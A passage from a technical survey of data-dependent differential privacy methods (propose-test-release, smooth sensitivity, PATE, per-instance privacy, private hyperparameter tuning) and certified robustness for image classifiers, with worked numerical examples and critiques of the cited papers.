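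One record reduced the count from 501 to 2, and noise of scale 1/ε can't hide a drop that large. With ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 30, so the original dataset almost always produces an answer and its neighbour almost always produces ⊥. The count is unsafe because it starts from the current median, which moves when the data change.

Fixed bins don't have this problem. If two neighbouring datasets are in the same bin, their counts are measured to the same edges and differ by at most 1. If they are in different bins, both counts are 1. The distance D in the standard procedure is also safe, because it is measured to a fixed set of datasets that violate the bound. In the example, D is 1 for both datasets, and the issuer would refuse in both cases. Anyone who replaces D with a more convenient number has to check that one record can't change that number by more than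 1.

### Smooth sensitivity, which always answers

In the smooth sensitivity method of Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, the issuer always publishes f(X) plus random noise scaled in proportion to the smooth sensitivity S(X). The method has no test and never outputs ⊥.

For the median, *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) prints the formula. Let x_m be the median of the sorted values and let c be the smoothing constant that discounts distant datasets. Then

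S(X) = max over k of e^(−ck) · max over t from 0 to k + 1 of (x_(m+t) − x_(m+t−k−1)).

The inner maximum is the largest local sensitivity that k changes to the dataset could produce. The issuer can use the same quantity in PTR, where D is the smallest k for which this maximum exceeds β. Computing the whole formula takes time proportional to n², which may be too slow for a large dataset.

The shape of the noise matters because two neighbouring datasets now have slightly different noise scales. With Laplace noise, the ratio between the two densities grows without limit far from the centre, and only a positive δ can account for this. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails, and the ratio there stays bounded, so it can give pure DP. However, it occasionally produces very large errors. One Cauchy draw in a hundred is more than 64 times the scale, compared with 4.6 times for Laplace noise.

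Bun and Steinke explain that tails about this heavy are unavoidable under pure DP. They found three noise distributions with lighter tails that satisfy concentrated DP, a somewhat weaker definition under which privacy losses also add up simply over many releases.

Dwork and Lei criticise smooth sensitivity because a single value that is exponentially far away may cause noise exponential in n, even if the local sensitivity is 0. But one record can change the smooth sensitivity by at most a factor of e^c, so the outlier itself can't be responsible for much of this noise. The noise is large because the permitted range is wide enough to include such a value, and it would be nearly as large without the outlier.

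Take the 1,001 evenly spaced values, with ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, which makes c about 0.034. If values can range from 0 to 100, the smooth sensitivity S(X) is about 1.1, and Laplace noise needs a scale of 2S(X)/ε, or 2.2. If the system instead accepts values up to a trillion, moving all 500 values above the median to the maximum would create a gap of a trillion. The discount for 500 changes is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the smooth sensitivity of the same dataset is still about 33,000.

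| Method, all with a total ε of at most 1 | Noise scale, values up to 100 | Noise scale, values up to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Smooth sensitivity | 2.2 | 66,000 |
| PTR with β = 4 | 8 | 8 |

If the range is unlimited, the smooth sensitivity of the median is infinite for every dataset, as Avella-Medina and Brunel note. PTR's noise doesn't change, because opening a gap wider than 4 takes 40 changes whatever the range is.

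In the bounded case, smooth sensitivity adds less noise than PTR and always answers, so an issuer who can state a credible range and compute S(X) has little reason to prefer PTR for a median. *Smooth Sensitivity Revisited* (2024) adds that PTR generally needs larger datasets. Part of the reason is that D can't exceed the number of records unless β is as large as the global sensitivity. With a threshold of 27.6, a dataset of 20 people would almost always produce ⊥.

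*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey, reports that the known mechanisms for smooth sensitivity do poorly when the answer has many dimensions. The method is still used for single numbers with a high global sensitivity. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) applies it to a family of inequality measures, so that the noise can depend on the observed incomes.

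### Computing the distance

Redberg and colleagues describe PTR's test as requiring a lot of computation for all but a few simple queries, such as the median or the mode. An issuer running the test by brute force would have to check every dataset within a few dozen changes of X. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose which 20 of 1,001 records to change, without counting the possible new values.

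Dwork and Lei had this problem with linear regression. They found a way to compute the distance for a robust regression method, but its running time grows as n^(p+1) for p coefficients. The privacy loss also grows, because the number of overlapping sets of bins doubles with each coefficient. The total loss is (2^p + 3p + 1)ε, which is 11ε for two coefficients and 1,055ε for ten. They left open how hard such distances are to compute in general.

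Later work mostly avoids computing the exact distance. Gu and Cai (2026), in *Learning Sparse Support under Differential Privacy*, use a score that is easier to compute. It may be positive only if no single change to the dataset would alter the answer, and changing one record may change the score by at most 1. Together, these conditions ensure that the score never overstates the dataset's stability. If the score understates it, the issuer refuses more often than necessary, but privacy is unaffected.

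Their paper uses the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to find which of many variables are related to an outcome. The answer is a list of variables. If no single record can alter the list, its local sensitivity is 0, so the issuer can publish it without noise and has to randomize only the decision to publish.

Gu and Cai also improve the random decision. With Laplace noise, even an extremely stable dataset has some chance of ⊥. They round the score up to a whole number k and publish the list with probability q_k, where q₀ = δ and

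q_(k+1) = min{1, e^ε · q_k + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − q_k − δ)}.

The middle term limits how much more likely an answer can become when the score rises by one, and the last term limits how much less likely ⊥ can become. Each q_k is as large as privacy allows. At ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, the probability of answering passes one half between scores of 24 and 25 and reaches exactly 1 at a score of 50.

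Gu and Cai stress that ⊥ is different from an empty list. An empty list means that the LASSO selected no variables, while ⊥ means only that the score was too low to guarantee an answer. An issuer should make this clear to readers, who could easily mistake a missing result for a negative one.

*Differentially Private Testing for Relevant Dependencies in High Dimensions* (Bastian, Dette and Dunsche, 2025) uses PTR as part of a larger procedure that tests whether any two of many variables, such as positions in a genome, have an association stronger than a given threshold. A test has much more power if it concentrates on the few pairs with the strongest associations, but a list of those pairs could reveal something about the people in the data.

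Their method sorts the estimated associations by strength and privately picks the position of the widest gap between consecutive values. It then checks whether the gap is too wide for one person to close. For Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, one person in a study of 1,000 can change each estimate by at most 0.004 and a gap by at most 0.008. The check adds noise to the gap and subtracts a safety margin. If the result is still above 0.008, one record can't change which pairs are above the gap, and the method can use them without adding noise to the list. (If there are too many pairs, it draws a random subset.)

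Finding the strongest pairs uses little of the privacy budget because the method draws on it only twice. Bastian and colleagues found that the standard alternative, which checks the pairs one by one, gave either poor estimates or poor privacy with so many variables.

If no clear gap exists, this step outputs ⊥, and the analyst uses a fallback test that doesn't need the list. There are two options, one based on a general bound for averages and the other on the theory of extreme values. Both are much weaker than the main test. In simulations where a clear gap did exist, even the better one performed far worse than the main test. After a refusal, the analyst still gets a result and loses only statistical power.

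### Choosing the proposal

The issuer also has to guess β. Redberg and colleagues describe the problem as finding a "Goldilocks" value, since a low guess leads to ⊥ and a high one adds more noise than necessary. Every attempt uses privacy budget, including failed ones.

Suppose the issuer of the 1,001 values tries β = 1, then 2, then 4, each with ε = 0.5, and stops at the first answer. The distances are 10, 20 and 40, so the first two attempts almost certainly fail and the third almost certainly succeeds. Dwork and Lei show that such a sequence has a smaller privacy loss than three separate releases, because a ⊥ adds only ε and at most one attempt produces an answer. The total is 4ε = 2 rather than 6ε = 3, which is still twice the loss from proposing β = 4 at the start.

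To keep the total at 1, the issuer would have to run each attempt with ε = 0.25. This would raise the threshold to 55.3 and double the noise on D. At D = 40, the chance of an answer would fall from 99.9% to 1.1%, so the good proposal would almost always fail as well.

For long lists of candidates, Redberg and colleagues adapt a method from research on private tuning. It tries a random number of proposals and publishes the result that scores best on public data. The total ε is roughly three times that of a single run, however many candidates there are. (They also extend PTR to test the privacy loss itself instead of the local sensitivity.)

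With three candidates, the suggested settings and a δ of one in a million per run, the formal total δ is about 0.59, which gives no protection. Reducing the total to two in a million would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per run. At ε = 0.5, that raises PTR's threshold from 27.6 to about 81.

Another approach is to compute a private upper bound on the sensitivity, instead of guessing one, and use it as the noise scale. *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (Pandey, Loh and colleagues, 2026) does this with smooth sensitivity. The logarithm of smooth sensitivity changes by at most the smoothing constant between neighbouring datasets, so a little noise is enough to hide one person's effect on it.

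Pandey and colleagues use the bound to publish confidence regions, which show how uncertain an estimate is. Researchers usually build one by recomputing the estimate on hundreds or thousands of random subsets of the data. Earlier private methods protected each of these results separately, so the total privacy loss grew with the number of subsets. The new method adds noise once, to the final width. If the smooth sensitivity is too large, the output remains private, but the region may no longer contain the true value as often as it should.

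Some methods need neither a proposal nor a formula for the function. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) describes a wrapper that an issuer can put around any function an analyst supplies. Its accuracy depends on how much removing records from the dataset changes the function's output. The wrapper can explore these removals without considering every value a new record might take.

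*Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) gives a faster method for functions that never decrease when records are added, such as a count of distinct values. It also proves a lower bound on how many times an algorithm must evaluate such a function if it can see only the function's outputs. The new method comes close to that bound, so an issuer who wants a substantially faster test has to use a specific property of the function, as Gu and Cai do with the LASSO.

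## Publishing a privacy figure computed from the data

PTR and smooth sensitivity publish a better answer when the dataset is easy. An issuer can also run a fixed algorithm, then calculate how much privacy the people in this dataset lost and publish that figure alongside the answer. The figure is often far below the worst-case ε, but it is computed from private records, so publishing it can reveal more about them.

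For the Laplace mechanism, the figure is easy to derive. Suppose the issuer publishes f(X) plus Laplace noise of scale b. By the same argument as for the worst-case guarantee, the logarithm of the ratio between the output densities for X and a neighbour Y is at most |f(X) − f(Y)|/b. The worst-case ε is the maximum of this over all pairs of neighbours. If X stays fixed and only Y varies, the maximum is

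ε(X) = LS(X)/b,

the local sensitivity divided by the noise scale. Redberg and colleagues call this the data-dependent privacy loss. Their definition requires the DP inequality to hold between X and each of its neighbours, in both directions, but not between other pairs of datasets.

Adding noise of scale 100 to the median of five values between 0 and 100 gives a worst-case ε of 1. The dataset {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} has a local sensitivity of 100, so its privacy figure ε(X) is 1. Its neighbour {0, 0, 0, 0, 100} has a local sensitivity of 0, so its ε(X) is 0. Both medians are 0, so the noisy answer doesn't help an observer tell the two datasets apart, but an observer who also sees ε(X) knows with certainty which one is real.

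The published privacy figure can even reveal a person's exact value. Suppose an observer knows that four of the five values are 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the fifth, v, is unknown. The median is 0 and the gap between it and the next value is v, so the published figure is v/100. If the issuer reports a privacy loss of 0.37, the observer can work out that the fifth person's value is 37.

The worst-case ε is the same for every dataset. As *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) points out, an agency can publish this ε and every detail of its mechanism, except the random numbers it drew, without weakening anyone's protection.

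### PATE: cheap answers when the teachers agree

The best-known system with a data-dependent figure is Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that works on large tasks. The issuer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, a "teacher", on each part. Every teacher then labels the same unlabelled public examples. For each example, the issuer counts the votes for each label, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each count, and outputs the label with the highest noisy count. A "student" model learns from these labels, and the issuer publishes only the student.

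Each person's record is in one teacher's data, so it can change at most one vote per example. If nearly all the teachers agree, one vote almost never matters, and the label reveals almost nothing about anyone. Let n* be the number of votes for the most popular label and n_i the number for another label i. The chance that the noise makes a different label win is at most

½ · Σ erfc((n* − n_i)/(2σ)),

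where the sum runs over the other labels and erfc is the complementary error function, a standard measure of the tail of a Gaussian. With two labels, the bound is exact. For votes of 200 to 50 and σ = 40, it is ½ · erfc(1.875), or about 0.004. For 130 to 120, it is ½ · erfc(0.125), or about 0.43, which is close to a coin flip.

To turn these chances into a privacy loss, Papernot and colleagues use Rényi DP. It compares the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets by a kind of average, rather than by the largest ratio between them, and a parameter called the order, λ, sets how much weight large ratios get. Losses at the same order add up over queries. A total of R at order λ implies (R + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1), δ)-DP. In the worst case, each label costs λ/σ². When a different label is unlikely to win, a second formula gives a lower cost, and the issuer uses the smaller of the two. With σ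 = 40 and λ = 14, the costs are:

| Votes | Chance of a different label | Privacy cost of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 10 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 200 to 50 | 0.004 | 0.0016 |
| 130 to 120 | 0.43 | 0.0088 (worst case) |

One label from a split vote costs about as much as 500 near-unanimous ones, and it is also more likely to be wrong. Papernot and colleagues therefore let the system abstain. Their rule, Confident-GNMax, has two steps:

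1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold T, output ⊥, and the student discards the example.
2. Otherwise, add fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ to all the counts and output the winning label.

The first step adds to the privacy loss on every query, so σ₁ has to be large, which makes the check crude. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the settings were 250 teachers, T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With these settings, an example with 240 votes for one label passes 61% of the time, and one with 130 votes passes 32% of the time. But each check adds at most 0.0003 to the privacy loss at order 14, about a twenty-eighth of the worst-case loss from releasing a label.

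The hardest test was Glyph, a task with 150 kinds of printed characters. It used about 65 million private images, at least a tenth of them mislabeled. Papernot and colleagues report that a student trained with Confident-GNMax reached 73.5% accuracy at ε = 1.02, compared with 82.2% for a model trained without privacy. The teachers left about 1,300 of 12,000 queries unanswered.

The results table gives different numbers for the same rule: 75.5% accuracy at ε = 2.03, with 10,762 queries answered. The appendix gives ε = 2.07 for the settings in that table, so the higher value is safer to quote. Both values are far below the 8.42 that a standard worst-case analysis would give. A second version of the rule, which also skips examples that the student already labels confidently and correctly, reached 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.84.

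### Adding noise to the cost itself

All these values of ε depend on how the teachers voted, so the issuer can't publish them as they are. Papernot and colleagues add noise to the total privacy loss before releasing it. They scale the noise using smooth sensitivity, which is small when most votes are far from a tie. Scaling it to the worst-case loss of a single query would be a mistake, because one record can change its teacher's votes on every query.

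In the MNIST experiment, the student submitted 640 examples and the teachers answered about 283. The total cost was 1.18 at order 14, which Papernot and colleagues convert to ε = 2.00 with δ of one in 100,000. The smooth sensitivity of the total was 0.0618. They multiplied it by 6.23 to get the standard deviation of the noise, 0.385. Releasing the noisy total is itself a private computation and costs another 0.52, so the published figure is 2.52 plus the noise. (They divide ln(1/δ) by 14 here, although their own conversion rule divides by λ − 1 = 13. With 13, both figures would be about 0.06 higher.)

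| Task | ε before adding noise | Centre of the published figure | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult (census records) | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, second version | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

Publishing the figure increases the privacy loss by 10% to 26%. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Papernot and colleagues chose some of the settings with a full view of the data. For real use, they suggest rules of thumb that need only a target ε and δ, such as setting the smoothness parameter to 0.4/λ.

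### Why a noisy cost is not a guarantee

Redberg and colleagues object that the published privacy loss can be lower than the real one. The noise is symmetric, so this happens half the time in the MNIST experiment. In about 9% of releases, the published figure would be below 2.00, the privacy loss from the labels alone. Readers can't correct for this by adding a margin of error, because the standard deviation of the noise depends on the smooth sensitivity, which is also private.

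They also point out that publishing the privacy figure doesn't improve the algorithm's DP guarantee, which has to cover datasets on which the teachers disagree. If all 640 MNIST queries had passed the check with split votes, the same settings would have given an ε of about 4.8. The issuer would still have trained and published the student, with a higher figure. Someone deciding whether to contribute their data can therefore rely only on the ε of about 4.8, plus the privacy loss from releasing the figure.

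Their reply is generalized PTR. Classic PTR tests a bound on the local sensitivity, whereas the generalized version tests a bound on the privacy loss itself:

1. Propose settings φ for the algorithm, such as a noise level, and a privacy budget ε.
2. Run a private test of whether the data-dependent loss ε_φ(X) is within the budget. The test must be (ε̂, δ̂)-DP, and if the loss exceeds the budget, the test may pass with probability at most δ′.
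3. If the test fails, output ⊥.
4. If it passes, run the algorithm with settings φ and publish the result.

Redberg and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is (ε + ε̂, δ + δ̂ + δ′)-DP, where δ is the failure allowance in the data-dependent loss. The proof has three cases:

- **The test fails.** The output ⊥ depends on the data only through the test, so its privacy loss is at most that of the test, (ε̂, δ̂).
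- **The test passes although the loss exceeds the budget.** The result may then expose somebody, but this happens with probability at most δ′, which the total δ includes.
- **The test passes and the loss is within the budget.** The issuer has released the outcome of an (ε̂, δ̂)-DP test and a result with a loss of at most (ε, δ), and the two add up. A neighbour of X may itself have a loss above ε, but this doesn't matter, because the data-dependent loss at X already covers the comparison with that neighbour in both directions.

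For the Laplace mechanism, ε(X) is the local sensitivity divided by the noise scale, so testing one is the same as testing the other, and the procedure reduces to classic PTR. (The formula in the paper that shows this prints the test's 0 and 1 the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would publish when the dataset is close to violating the bound and refuse when it is safe.)

With generalized PTR, the issuer announces ε + ε̂ before looking at the data. This figure is the same for every dataset, so it reveals nothing, and readers can rely on it as a guarantee. The actual loss affects only whether the issuer releases a result.

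To apply this to PATE, Redberg and colleagues need a private upper bound on the privacy loss. They first publish a noisy upper bound on the smooth sensitivity, then use it to add a safety margin to the noisy privacy loss, so that the total is almost certainly an overestimate. If the total is within the privacy budget, the issuer publishes the student model.

The margin can be large. Under their formula, with δ of one in 100,000, it is at least five standard deviations of the noise. For Papernot and colleagues' MNIST experiment, that would add about 2.0 to the 2.52. An issuer with those settings would need a budget of around 4.5, close to the worst-case 4.8.

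Generalized PTR does better when the teachers agree strongly. Redberg and colleagues trained 400 teachers on MNIST and had them label 200 images. On images with high agreement, the method needed a smaller budget than the worst-case analysis over a wide range of noise levels. On images with low agreement, it did well only when the noise was small, and the worst-case analysis did better at higher noise levels.

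Generalized PTR also works for algorithms whose sensitivity is unlimited. In linear regression, a few extreme records can make the fitted coefficients arbitrarily sensitive to one person's data. Redberg and colleagues apply generalized PTR to an algorithm that publishes one random draw from a distribution centred on the best fit. The algorithm's privacy loss depends on the dataset through only three quantities, including the size of the fitted coefficients. The issuer publishes noisy versions of these quantities, uses them to compute an upper bound on the loss, and tests that bound. On several public datasets, this method had a lower prediction error than three existing private methods.

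### A separate figure for each person

ε(X) covers whoever is most exposed in the dataset. The per-instance loss covers only one person, and *Per-instance Differential Privacy* works it out for regression. The loss is small for people who have little influence on the fitted model and whose outcomes the other records predict well.

According to *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), a person's privacy loss approaches the worst-case ε only if they are an outlier. An issuer that published each person's loss by name would therefore reveal who the outliers are.

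Even telling people their own loss in confidence isn't safe. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* describes the loss as a "confidential certificate" that the data holder can compute but shouldn't share, even with contributors. Redberg and Wang show why with an example. An issuer counts the people who have some condition and publishes the count plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Someone with the condition who isn't in the dataset asks what her loss would be. The issuer computes it for the output it actually published, which Redberg and Wang call the ex-post loss. If Q is the true count and o the published one, her loss is

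|o − Q − ½|/σ².

Suppose σ = 10, the true count Q is 37 and the published count o is 41.3. Her loss is 3.8/100 = 0.038. She knows o, σ and her loss, so she can solve for Q = 40.8 ± 3.8, which is either 37 or 44.6. Only 37 is a whole number, so she learns the exact count that the noise was supposed to hide.

Redberg and Wang's solution is to publish a function rather than individual figures. Anyone can enter their own record and get an upper bound on their privacy loss. The bound depends on other people's records only through what the issuer has already released or has made private with noise. People can therefore share their results, or try as many invented records as they like, without weakening the guarantee.

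They built this for models such as logistic regression, trained by a method that adds random noise to the training objective. The exact loss depends on the dataset through two quantities: how much influence a record has on the model, and how the slope of the training objective lines up with the slope of that person's own prediction error. The issuer can deal with them in two ways:

- **Use a limit that holds for any dataset.** The function then depends only on the published model, and releasing it uses no privacy budget. The bounds are looser, and there is a small chance that a bound is too low.
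- **Release noisy estimates of both quantities.** The bounds are closer to the true losses, but the estimates use up privacy budget. The theory guarantees only that a bound is at most 12 times the true loss plus an extra term for the noise.

Redberg and Wang compared the two functions on records of 30,000 credit card clients, with a total ε of 1. One function uses no privacy budget, so the whole budget went to the model. For the more accurate function, they used 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the estimates. Its reported losses were much closer to the true ones, but the smaller budget for the model meant more noise in it. They found that this function lost its advantage once they counted the budget used for the estimates. An issuer whose main product is the model should therefore start with the function that uses no budget.

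In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and Pujol (2023) also publish a function, but for business statistics, where a single large employer can dominate a total. With a worst-case guarantee, the agency would have to add enough noise to hide that employer or reduce the employer's figure. Under their method, the agency announces in advance how the privacy loss depends on a record's value. In one of their examples, the loss is a basic amount ρ for every 50 employees, rounded up, so a business with 150 employees has a loss of 3ρ.

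The rule is public, but each business's loss must stay secret. If a company announced a loss of 3ρ, readers would learn that it has between 101 and 150 employees. The method also sets no upper limit on the loss, so the largest employers may have very little protection. With the original technique, the loss grows with the square of a record's size. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) develops mechanisms with slower growth, which greatly reduce the losses of the most influential records.

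### When people choose their own figure

In another approach, individual differential privacy, people choose their own ε before training starts. That figure doesn't depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about anyone's record. However, *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) found that other contributors' choices can affect the actual risk a person faces at their chosen ε.

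Researchers have studied systems that train a model on random batches of records and include people with a stricter ε less often. The average batch size has to stay the same. Suppose it is 10% of the records, and half of the people choose a strict ε while the other half choose one that lets the system sample them three times as often. The sampling rates are then 5% and 15%. If 80% of people choose the strict setting, the rates rise to about 7% and 21%, and the system has to add about 43% more noise to meet everyone's ε.

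Everyone still has the ε they chose, at the stated δ. But a pair (ε, δ) describes only one point on a curve, since every algorithm has a different δ for each ε. With a different mix of sampling and noise, the curve can pass through the same point and be worse elsewhere. Kaiser and colleagues show two mechanisms that are both (2, 0.08)-DP, but an attacker's chance of success at membership inference clearly differs between them.

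A group of contributors, or the organisation that assigns the budgets, can exploit this by choosing values of ε that make a particular person easier to identify. The attack succeeded against 62% of the targeted individuals without breaking any formal guarantee. Kaiser and colleagues propose that issuers include a third number alongside ε and δ, to limit how far a person's risk can exceed the level implied by the first two.

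### The price of choosing settings on private data

All the figures so far assume that the issuer fixed the algorithm's settings without looking at the private data. In practice, people try several noise levels, thresholds or learning rates and keep whichever works best. That choice depends on the private data, so it can also reveal information about the data.

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, show that if an issuer runs K candidates, each ε-DP, and publishes only the best result, the total privacy loss can be as high as Kε. Publishing one result rather than K doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, because when the best score is poor, readers learn that every other candidate did at least as badly. Suppose a single run has a 10% chance of a poor score on one dataset and a 16.5% chance on its neighbour, which is consistent with ε = 0.5. The chance that all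 ten runs score poorly then differs between the two datasets by a factor of about 148, or e⁵, so the total ε is 5.

Their remedy is to make a random number of runs, a method Redberg and colleagues adapted for choosing PTR's proposal. The total privacy loss is at most 3ε. The issuer picks a candidate at random, runs it, and then stops with a small probability γ. Otherwise, it picks again. When it stops, it publishes the best result.

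A short calculation shows where the 3 comes from. Let p be the probability that a single run produces a particular result y, and H the probability that a single run scores at least as well as y. If there are no ties, the probability that the issuer publishes y is

γ · p / (γ + (1 − γ) · H)².

Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes p by at most a factor of e^ε. It also changes H, and therefore the expression in brackets, by at most the same factor. That expression is squared, so the whole probability changes by at most a factor of e^(3ε).

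For the ten candidates with ε = 0.5, the total is 1.5 instead of 5, but this takes more computing. The average number of runs is 1/γ, and Redberg and colleagues suggest setting γ to about 1/(10k) for k candidates, so that the issuer is likely to try them all. For ten candidates, this means an average of 100 runs.

If the issuer can name a good enough target score in advance, it can repeat the run until one reaches the target and publish that result. The probability of publishing y is then p, the probability that a single run produces y, divided by the probability that a run reaches the target. Each probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε, so the privacy parameter for the published result is 2ε. Liu and Talwar prove that this factor of two is unavoidable in general. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) later got arbitrarily close to 2ε without a target score.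 *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) gives tighter bounds for candidates with a positive δ, and these bounds also allow more accurate results under generalized PTR.

These methods assume that all the candidates have the same ε, so they don't help an issuer who wants to choose ε. A common approach is to start with a small ε and double it until the result is accurate enough. The total ε can then be up to four times the smallest value that would have worked, because the last doubling may overshoot by a factor of two and including the earlier attempts can double the total again.

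*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reduces the privacy loss to about twice the ε of the winning candidate. Suppose the candidates have ε of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the one with 0.5 wins. The loss is about 1 even if the issuer also ran the candidate with ε = 2 and rejected its result, which Ghazi and colleagues call surprising.

The issuer can publish this figure safely, even though it varies between runs, because anyone can work it out from the published result, which names the winning candidate. By contrast, ε(X) depends on the dataset in ways the output doesn't show. The disadvantage is that contributors don't know the figure before the run, when the issuer can promise them only about 4, twice the largest ε on the list.

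Many published privacy figures leave out the privacy loss from tuning. *DC-SGD* (2025), which presents a private training method with fewer settings to tune, notes that most existing work ignores this loss. For example, Papernot and colleagues searched a grid of values for T, σ₁ and σ₂, but their ε of 2.52 for MNIST doesn't account for that search. A reader who sees a small ε should therefore ask how the issuer chose the settings and on which data.

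An issuer can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by tuning on public data or by using an algorithm with nothing to tune. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) takes the second approach and looks for a way to set the learning rate that works across datasets and tasks. With such a method, the issuer trains the model once and can use the whole privacy budget on that run.

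## Issuing a robustness certificate with each prediction

A robustness certificate describes how strongly a single prediction depends on the exact input, much as a privacy figure describes how strongly a published result depends on one person's record. Image classifiers need this check because an attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

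### Randomised smoothing

The main way to certify large image models, randomised smoothing, grew out of DP. The issuer adds the noise to the input instead of the output, so that two nearby images turn into almost the same mix of noisy images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy, and return the most common label, A.
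3. Estimate p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the label A, and p_B, the probability for the runner-up.
4. Certify the label A within the radius

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard Gaussian variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · 2.56, or about 0.64.

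To see where the formula comes from, suppose the base classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane. If 90% of the noisy copies stay on the A side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the plane. Moving the image by 0.64 straight towards the plane puts it on the boundary, where only half of the copies get the label A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case. With any other boundary and the same two probabilities, the image can move at least as far before A loses its majority.

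The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in every value, or a change of 163 levels in a single value. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a change of less than half a level in every value.

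The issuer can't know p_A exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) follow the usual practice of taking 100,000 noisy copies and accepting a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. If 90% of the copies are labelled A, the certified radius is 0.63, whereas with 100 copies it would be about 0.4. The system abstains if the cautious estimate is one half or lower.

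The certificate applies to the label that the base classifier assigns most often across noisy copies of the input. If an issuer deploys the base classifier without the noise, the certificate does not cover that classifier's predictions.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a certificate without random samples. The issuer sets the largest change allowed in each pixel, which turns every input value into an interval, and then calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and each can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, its output is 0.7, give or take 0.3. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The method treats each unit's extremes as if they could all occur together,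 so its ranges are wider than the real ones and generally get looser as networks grow. A failed certificate therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that every input within distance r of the given image gets the same label. So if an attacker made the image by changing an original by less than r, the change didn't affect the label. The certificate doesn't rule out a larger change, and the label may be wrong even without an attack.

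*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate can't be used to tell them apart. A certificate rules out only manipulations that stay within its radius and change the label, but specialists sometimes overstate this guarantee. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write that a certificate can guarantee "that the input was not manipulated by an attacker".

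### Inferring who was in the training data

A certificate depends on the model, which depends on its training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether an attacker could use this dependence to identify training images. They used three training methods that involve certification. For each image, they computed the model's verified worst-case confidence, a lower bound on its confidence in the correct label under any allowed change to the image. Their attacker guesses that an image was in the training data if this bound is above a threshold.

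The attack makes sense because the training method enforces robustness only around the training images. If the model has learned those images closely, it is much more robust around them than around new ones.

Half of the test cases were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Yale Face, a set of photographs of 38 people, the attack on a model trained with interval bounds was right 76.05% of the time. An attacker who used plain confidence scores against an ordinary model was right 55.85% of the time. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the margin over 50%, so the advantage was 52.1% for the model trained with interval bounds, about 4.5 times the 11.7% for the ordinary model.

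Most of the increase came from the worst-case bound. When the attacker used only the certified model's ordinary confidence scores, which also leak some membership information, the success rate was 60.45%.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the attack barely beat guessing:

| Data and training method | Certified with the correct label: training images | Certified with the correct label: new images | Correct guesses, certified model | Correct guesses, ordinary model |
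|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, interval bounds | 89.6% | 36.8% | 76.05% | 55.85% |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval bounds | 79.2% | 74.2% | 52.67% | 57.12% |
| Part of CIFAR-10, linear relaxation | 99.9% | 54.7% | 78.20% | 71.50% |

Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models fit their training data. The Yale Face model could certify its training images far more often than new ones. The Fashion-MNIST model fitted even its training images poorly, so there was little gap between training and new images for an attacker to exploit.

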